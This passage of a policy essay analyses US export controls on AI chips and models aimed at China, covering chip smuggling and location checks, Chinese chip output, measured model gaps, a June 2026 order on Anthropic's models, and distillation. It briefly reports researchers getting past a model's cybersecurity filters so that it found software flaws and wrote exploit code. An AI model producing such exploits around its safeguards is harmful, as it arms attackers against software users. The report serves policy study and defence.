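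The rule's legal basis is disputed. BIS maintains that its October 2023 rule already banned exports of chips for this purpose. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this claim, because companies had thought for years that renting was legal. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that BIS thought it lacked that power. The House of Representatives has passed such a bill, but the Senate has not. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future shipments.

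The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements. According to Holland & Knight, it also covers most exports to the United Arab Emirates and will immediately disrupt work for some chip designers in Israel. The rule thus burdens friendly countries that had little say in it. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries.

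How much the ban on renting adds to the American lead depends on how quickly renters can get computing power another way, whether from smuggled chips, licensed H200s or Chinese chips. If the rule leads many of them to buy smuggled chips, Washington will have closed one route and pushed them towards another that it could not close.

### Checking where a chip is

At present, inspectors mostly check where chips are by visiting in person. Super Micro's alleged smugglers prepared for such visits by filling a data centre with dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers. One of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

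Avellar and Grunewald recommend measuring how quickly a chip responds to a message. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, which the chip answers with a digital signature that no other chip can produce. The server measures the time t until the answer arrives. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be no farther away than

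d = 200 km/ms × t ÷ 2.

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's answer 5 milliseconds after querying it, the chip is within 500 kilometres, which is consistent with a data centre in Malaysia. An answer from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds by fibre. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem closer.

The method needs no visit, costs little and uses security features that existing chips already have. It cannot locate a chip that is in a crate or a warehouse, where smugglers are most likely to divert it, or one that its owner keeps offline. A failure to respond would be a reason to investigate, but someone would have to inspect the site, and BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. For such cases Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking the owner at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen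 chips, which an owner who has only dummies could not do.

Senators are considering bills that would have the Commerce Department track AI chips, let Congress review licences for China, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. The Justice Department has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

Location tracking would have helped with the rack in Shanghai, which should have failed a check as soon as its new owner connected it to the internet. It would not have helped with the chips that Megaspeed rented out from Malaysia, because those were where the company said they were. To find out who is using a chip, officials would need to audit the data centre's customer accounts, and even an audit could miss a Chinese company that opened its account through a subsidiary or a middleman.

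## China's own chips and the measured gap in AI models

Chinese AI companies would have little reason to smuggle or rent Nvidia chips if Chinese factories could make enough good ones. Premise 4 of the argument for denial is that China can't do this soon and has no adequate substitute.

### What limits Chinese chip production

Chipmakers print circuits on silicon with light, and a shorter wavelength prints finer patterns. The Dutch government has blocked sales of ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China since 2019, so SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, uses older machines that print with longer-wavelength light. SMIC can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes time, costs money and can go wrong. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as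 many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch expects TSMC to keep this advantage through 2030, because China is unlikely to have its own EUV machines before then.

SMIC also has to throw away more of what it makes. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put its yield, the share of chips that work, below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of dies (single pieces of silicon) of area A that have no defect is

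Y = e^(−D × A),

so large dies fail more often than small ones. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, seems to have allowed for this. Its main 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the 2026 model, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm². If 40% of the larger dies worked, about 58% of the smaller ones would, but each finished chip has less silicon to compute with.

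For now, the tightest limit on China's production of AI chips is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the American ban of December 2024, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce its own in quantity. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. About 240,000 of them, or 16%, would have Chinese high-bandwidth memory, 750,000 would use a slower kind of memory, and the rest would depend on foreign stacks that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled.

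Huawei also got much of its silicon from abroad until recently. Shell companies obtained more than two million dies for it from TSMC despite the export controls. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calls this stock a "die bank" and judges that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without it. Production in 2026 is therefore a better test of what SMIC can do than Huawei's earlier shipments.

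### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

Epoch expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei will make. The average Nvidia chip has more than six times the processing power of Huawei's. Epoch's forecasts for later years depend mainly on how much memory Huawei can get.

| Year and memory supply | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
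| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | About 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled memory | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese memory | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

Huawei's share drops from 4% to 1% because the 2028 figure excludes foreign memory and slower types of memory, not because Epoch expects Chinese factories to do worse. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026, so by the same measure its share doubles by 2028. The smuggling scenario would need more than $40 billion worth of memory, which Epoch considers implausible.

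Huawei's 2028 share rises to about 3% when measured by memory bandwidth instead of processing power. Huawei's chips probably perform worse than their specifications suggest, because Nvidia's software is much more mature. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete the run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

American officials have underestimated Huawei before. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch now estimates that it made 800,000, though many contained foreign dies and memory. Wccftech's *China AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand* cites a much more optimistic forecast by the investment firm Bernstein. That forecast could be right even if China makes only a small fraction of what Nvidia sells worldwide, because it compares China's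 output with its own customers' demand for Chinese chips. Estimates for individual chips differ less. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that the best American chip is about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Epoch's forecast for 2027 is almost the same.

### Did the controls hasten self-sufficiency?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company lost its Chinese market because of export controls. Like Lutnick, he argues for selling China more chips to keep its developers on American technology. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* points out that this would also make Nvidia the most money. But the controls have clearly sent customers to Huawei. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls and, by Huang's figure, 50% in May 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could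 seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Having more customers also helps Huawei improve its software, because developers who have to use its Ascend chips find faults that it can fix.

After the United States allowed H200 sales in January 2026, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying the chips in order to protect its own chip industry. This suggests that American controls were not the main reason for China's pursuit of self-sufficiency, though Beijing may have concluded from earlier bans that Washington could cut off the supply again. A Chinese government plan for AI identified hardware as a weakness in 2017, before the Dutch blocked EUV sales, so the controls did not create the ambition. Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. In 2026 they bought more than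 a million of its gaming and design graphics cards, which fall just under the export limits, to use for AI.

In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), Chris Miller, the historian who compared export controls to sand in the gears, considers what would have happened without the ban on chipmaking machines. SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably bought many more with help from the Chinese state. Miller thinks it would have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC but far ahead of Samsung and Intel. Western companies might then have invested less, expecting SMIC to drive down prices. CXMT could also have made better memory.

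That scenario assumes that SMIC would have learned to use the new machines quickly. It might not have, since China struggled for a long time to build the Spey jet engine under licence. But SMIC already produces chips in quantity with worse equipment, so it would have started from a much stronger position than China's engine makers did in 1975.

A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, while a ban on EUV chipmaking machines limits how many good chips Huawei can make for them. Since Huawei is short of memory rather than customers, the limits on production have probably mattered more so far. The controls seem to have made China try harder to make its own chips but produce fewer than it otherwise would have. That could change in the 2030s if the extra effort leads to Chinese EUV machines.

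### How much computing power China has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from 5% to 14%, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the low figure, just over 5% at the end of 2025. It covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies own, and excludes smuggled and rented ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both, along with chips from smaller Chinese makers, and reaches 14%, or 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of about 20 million worldwide.

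| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Running total | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 0.46 million | 2% |
| Huawei | 701,000 | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Other Chinese makers | 203,000 | 1.36 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 2.84 million | 14% |

The total after the second row covers roughly what Epoch counted and is close to Epoch's figure. The total after the fourth row covers all the chips inside China and is close to the 10% Epoch later calculated from customs and production data.

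The last two rows are the least certain. ChinaTalk's 90% range is 190,000 to 1.3 million for smuggled chips, 600,000 to 1.8 million for rented ones, and 1.8 to 4.8 million for the total. A colleague who worked backwards from what Chinese models need for training and use also arrived at about 2.8 million, but both estimates are so uncertain that the match could be luck. China also may not use all the chips it has. Miller cites media reports that up to 80% of its AI chips stood idle, many of them in badly run data centres owned by state companies.

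### Measuring the gap in models

An American model has ranked first on Epoch AI's capabilities index at every point since 2023. In data up to December 2025, Epoch found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The gap varies partly because it jumps when an American company releases a model and falls when a Chinese company does.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a gap of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had evaluated. It treated models as students and test questions as exam questions. In its statistical model, the chance p that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

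p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI estimated every θ and δ from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, then compared the abilities of the best American and Chinese models over time. DeepSeek V4's estimated ability matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 level with American models that were only two months old.

The difference comes from the choice of tests. On well-known mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 was within four percentage points of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. On two tests whose questions are not public, it scored 46% and 44%, while GPT-5.5 scored 79% and 78%. A developer can tune a model to familiar questions, so the unpublished tests are better evidence. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and notes that Artificial Analysis's index showed a steady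 gap, while CAISI found a widening one. However, CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, which left it less room to choose flattering ones.

Several estimates from 2026 measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. They are a rough guide to China's position because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI put the gap at an average of four months since January. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, used the length of the tasks that models can complete and got 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months, which covers only hacking skills.

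The latest figures are slightly larger. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites an Epoch estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap for the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and a warning that the gap could reach nine months. In December, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also estimated the gap at six to seven months.

| Source | Date | Models compared | Gap in months |
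|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Chinese and American | 7 on average (4–14) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed | 4 on average since January |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed, hacking only | 4–7 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed | 4.4 |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | GLM-5.3 and American | 6–7, perhaps rising to 9 |
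| ChinaTalk | December 2026 | Chinese and American | 6–7 |

Some news reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. But in late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, 28% below the best American model's 65. New American models account for some of the change, but the percentage also depends on the test. When most models can answer nearly every question on a test, a model many months behind may score only a few points lower.

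All these estimates compare models that the public can use. Anthropic and OpenAI often wait months before releasing their best models, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. For this reason, ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead, bringing it to eight or nine months. If American companies start waiting longer before each release, the gap between public models will shrink even though their lead has not.

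### From computing power to months

A simple formula shows how large the gap should be if computing power were the only difference. "Effective compute" is the amount of processing that goes into a model multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so it grows when developers buy more chips or find better ways to use them. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows g-fold each year and the rival always has 1/k as much. The leader was at the rival's present level L years ago, when its own effective compute was 1/k of today's. Therefore g^L = k, and

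L = log k ÷ log g.

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the leading American AI companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting rented chips. IFP expects that advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months, which implies that g is about 13.

Other evidence suggests faster growth. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Its two calculations give 16-fold and 60-fold, and its best guess for the next year is 20-fold. Growth in hardware would come on top of that. However, these figures measure how fast developers catch up with a level someone else has reached, so they may include gains from copying, which the formula that uses g is meant to leave out. Epoch AI's *The least understood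 driver of AI progress* warns that changing some assumptions can shift estimates of this kind almost tenfold.

The value of k is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses a ratio of about ten between the leading companies and many of their Chinese competitors. ChinaTalk's totals imply that the rest of the world has about six times as much computing power as China. This ratio is lower than IFP's 16 partly because ChinaTalk's totals compare China with everyone else, while IFP compares the leading companies. The table gives the expected lag in months.

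| Leader's advantage in compute (k) | g = 13 | g = 20 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| 16 | 13.0 | 11.1 | 8.1 |

IFP's values imply that China should be 13 months behind, but the observed gap is only six or seven months. IFP attributes the difference to distillation from American models. At g = 13, a gain of six and a half months is equivalent to having four times as many chips. But with k = 10 and g = 60, the expected lag is 6.7 months, which matches the observed gap without any copying. Adding ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models makes a match even easier. IFP's calculation therefore fits the view that copying keeps China close, but doesn't prove it.

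Chinese developers can also save computing power by following American companies. They know which methods have worked, and can often buy training data for much less than the American companies paid a few months earlier. Epoch gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months.

Talent and electricity, often cited as Chinese advantages, probably explain less. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it needs more chips to use the extra power for computing.

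The formula also shows why a lead, measured in months, can shrink even if the rival gets no more chips. If g rises from 13 to 60, a 16-fold advantage amounts to a lead of about 8 months instead of 13. Each of those months contains more progress, as the blogger Zvi noted in *On Kimi K3* in July 2026 ("the months are denser now").

### Two readings of the gap

Supporters of the controls think the gap would be much wider if Chinese companies could not copy American models or get American chips. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies, argues that stopping distillation and closing loopholes in the chip rules could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. At g = 13, computing power alone would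 produce a 24-month lead only if American companies had 169 times as much as Chinese companies, roughly ten times today's ratio.

The other reading is that chip controls have done little to hold back Chinese models. Miller concluded in 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in model quality, though they had badly hurt China's chip production. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that distillation helps but doesn't think it accounts for most Chinese progress. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in 2026 that Chinese laboratories were making genuine innovations, which American researchers recognise. Epoch agrees that the laboratories are inventive but doubts that they innovate faster than American companies, because testing new ideas also takes a lot of computing power.

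Neither reading says how many months the controls themselves have added. If Chinese companies would have faced a ratio of k₀ without the controls and face k with them, the controls add

log(k ÷ k₀) ÷ log g

years to the lead, before any copying. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If they could have afforded only a tenth of the computing power anyway, the controls raised the ratio from 10 to 16 and added about two months at g = 13. If they could have bought a quarter as much, the controls added six and a half.

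Chinese companies may be able to spend more on AI than their AI revenue suggests, because Alibaba and Tencent have large incomes from other businesses. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. This supports the larger estimate, though it describes only one company.

The effect could grow, because American companies are building data centres much faster than Chinese ones can get chips for theirs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If k keeps rising, Chinese companies will take longer than the present gap of six or seven months to reach today's American level.

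## Controlling who may use an AI model

Limits on chips don't stop a Chinese company from using an American model over the internet. To prevent that, a government has to control access to software, as the United States tried to do earlier with encryption.

### The encryption rules of the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Into the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could usually export only programs with 40-bit keys, which intelligence agencies could break. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so finding a 40-bit key by trial and error takes at most

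2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²

attempts. Americans could buy programs with 128-bit keys, which take about 3 × 10²⁶ times as much work to break.

The rules collapsed because encryption required nothing scarce. Mathematicians had published the main methods in the 1970s, any computer could run them, and people anywhere could copy a leaked program. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. The rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters exported the program's code in books, which volunteers in Europe scanned to rebuild the program. Foreign companies also sold strong encryption, and American companies complained of lost sales. In January 2000 the government let companies export encryption of any strength to most foreign customers.

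Premises 1 and 2 failed, since the capability did not depend on a few inputs and the United States did not control the inputs that it did depend on. The rules still had some effect while they lasted, because many foreigners used the weak export versions of American web browsers, which suited American intelligence. But in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, which let attackers break into supposedly secure connections, including those of Americans.

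A closed AI model is easier to control than PGP because its users never get a copy, and the company running it can refuse requests, record them or close accounts. But the company usually doesn't know a user's nationality, which became important in June 2026.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for the general public and used small AI systems as filters to block most cybersecurity work. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding and fixing software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

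On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to a "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

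Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter did not explain what those services might use the models for. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear some factual basis, but finds no precedent for responding with a licence requirement that covers every foreigner in the world.

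The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If Anthropic is right, this capability was already available in China, and the order would have failed the old test of foreign availability. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and it tested only what the Amazon researchers had reported, not everything the model could do without its filters.

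On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether unrestricted models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). At a hearing in July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said the department had acted on its own assessment of the risk. He said the department had not put the order through the interagency review that licences receive, and did not have to (S&P Global (2026)).

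Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that a second letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Fable stayed restricted, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, but only for government-approved users. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners.

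Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable was back the next day. In return, Anthropic had promised, among other things, to report security risks and malicious use and to work with the government on future releases (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The department kept the right to bring the controls back. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but stops more harmless programming requests than before.

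The order took effect within hours, whereas BIS had taken a year to restrict one of Nvidia's redesigned chips. But there is no public evidence that the order hurt any foreign intelligence service, and it certainly hurt other users, including companies looking for flaws in their own software. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

Keeping the order in force could also have slowed American research. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) states that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. The order must have barred a smaller share, because it exempted citizens and permanent residents, but some of the people it barred may have been needed to repair the filters.

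### Is an answer an export?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might have been trying to control. The first is the model's weights, which fit export law best because they are a piece of technology that someone can send abroad. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect the company's foreign employees and not its customers. The second is particular answers from the model. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. The third and broadest is any use of the model, which the letter seems to have covered.

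The legal case for controlling all use is weak. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's computer is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it added that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release. The pending bill to give BIS power over remote access also suggests that BIS lacks that power now.

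The government could reply that access amounts to release, because a customer who asks enough questions can train a copy of the model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay in the Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which it can run. Showing controlled source code to a foreigner in the United States is a deemed export, but giving them object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, a model's answers shouldn't count as a release just because someone could use them for distillation.

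The comparison works better for a foreign engineer in California than for a customer in Paris, because sending object code abroad is an export. For the customer in Paris, the question is whether the company has sent anything controlled, and an ordinary answer about a spreadsheet contains nothing controlled. An American company with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left the question open.

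The Biden administration had tried a control that fitted the law better. Its AI diffusion rule added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training such a model would take about 33,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed for three months. The rule exempted open-weight models because anyone could already download them. The Trump administration removed the entry without enforcing it, according to Holland & Knight.

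BIS therefore has no general rule for AI models, but it can still send another letter. Companies' showing their models to the government before release is officially voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that they now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they don't.

### Learning from a model's answers

In distillation, the model in training, the student, learns from the answers of a stronger model, the teacher. The training works much like ordinary training on text. For an answer of N words, the software adjusts the student's weights to reduce

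loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(wordₜ | question, earlier words),

where p is the probability the student gave to the word the teacher actually wrote. The lower the loss, the more likely the student is to write the same answer. The original form of distillation also used the probabilities the teacher gave to the words it did not choose. A customer normally sees only the finished text and so learns less from each word.

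Even a small set of one model's answers can help train another. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, draws on more than 300 Chinese documents. In one case it describes, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used them to build 10,750 bilingual training examples for an Alibaba model. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

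How much a model learns from another model's answers depends on its size and on the skill being learned. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models trained on R1's answers. Parameter counts here include only the parameters a model uses for each word.

| Model | Parameters | Competition maths (AIME) | Maths problems (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
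| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student almost matches its teacher on ordinary maths problems but scores 22 points lower on science, which requires more knowledge. DeepSeek could also train the students on R1's full written reasoning. Foreign customers of American companies lack this advantage because those companies mostly hide or shorten their models' reasoning.

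Distillation replaces only part of a developer's work. A model usually needs practice by trial and error to learn to carry out long tasks, and the developer has to build the practice tasks and pay for the chips. A rival also cannot distill a model that the leader keeps private, so distillation lets it follow the leader but not overtake it.

The answers needed to distil a model are cheap. Epoch reports that about four billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil R1, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude, Anthropic's family of models. At the $15 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for a mid-range Claude model's output in 2025, 100 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million.

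Epoch's rough guess is that distillation lets a developer match a leading model's broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. A developer that needs only 1/s as much computing power catches up by log s ÷ log g years, where g is the yearly growth in the leader's effective compute. If g is 13, a developer catches up by about five months with a threefold saving and about seven and a half months with a fivefold saving. If g is 60, the figures are about three and five months. These figures are large compared with the gap between the two countries' best models, but they rest on a guess based on a few tests and models.

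### The accusations of September 2026

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, using fraudulent accounts and intermediaries to hide their identities. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew, but gave no direct evidence, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

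They also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model misleading, because it left out the cost of the data obtained by distillation. Yet nearly all the American models they list as DeepSeek's targets, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out after V3 and R1, so these could have helped only later versions. Of those listed, only some variants of GPT-4 were available early enough to have helped V3 or R1.

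The timing also limits how much Moonshot could have used Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3, as it is accused of doing. Fable was available for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot announced Kimi-K3 on 16 July. That gave Moonshot about 18 days, enough to refine a nearly finished model but not to train one from scratch. The June order had a different purpose, but it blocked such use for about half the time between the launches of Fable and Kimi-K3.

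Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, collects them from the company's February and June disclosures.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 |

Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these numbers, and they leave out other American companies' models. They are not evidence that more copying produces a better model, since Moonshot built Kimi-K3 after far fewer recorded exchanges than Alibaba had. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

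China's commerce ministry called the agencies' accusations groundless the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary and not illegal in itself, but its answer doesn't address the American complaint, which is about false accounts and broken terms of use. In private talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting on cases of intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments.

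The agencies recommended that American companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find with one another, and quietly give suspected accounts worse answers. Each measure has a drawback. A large business customer can look much like a distiller, competing companies have no established way to share this information, and honest users may now wonder whether they are getting the best answers. A slow defence would also miss much of the copying, since MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

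It is still unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The timing supports the second view. According to SCSP's reading of Epoch's capabilities index, the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. The agencies trace the organised campaigns only to late 2024, when most of that narrowing had already happened. By November 2025, a year into the alleged campaigns, the lead had grown again to about 9 points. Chinese companies may have copied on a smaller scale earlier, and the lead might have grown more without distillation, but the alleged campaigns began too late to explain most of the original catch-up.

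### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up every control that Anthropic used in June. It can't close an account, add a filter to downloaded copies, or see how people use them. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. An open-weight model is therefore in the same position as PGP, except that it needs better hardware. Kimi-K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to four bits each, enough to fill the memory of 18 H100s. A company or a government agency can easily rent that many.

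Woodward and Rogoyski report that the American and British governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi-K3's hacking skills in July. On 41 tasks based on recent flaws in browser software, Kimi-K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models did on about 20. In a simulated company network, Kimi-K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The institutes had turned off safeguards on the closed models to measure their full capabilities. Kimi-K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

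The results support restricting the best closed models, which could do things that no open model could. But if open models reach the same level in four to seven months, withholding a model from foreigners delays them by only about that long, and afterwards the ban mainly drives away the leader's customers. Regulating American companies would not stop open models from catching up, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

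### Allies and Chinese models

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that cutting off foreign users leads them to choose Chinese models. Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the June shutdown and advertised the model as having no borders. A Japanese company promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese models' share rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that national AI projects in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates build on Alibaba's models.

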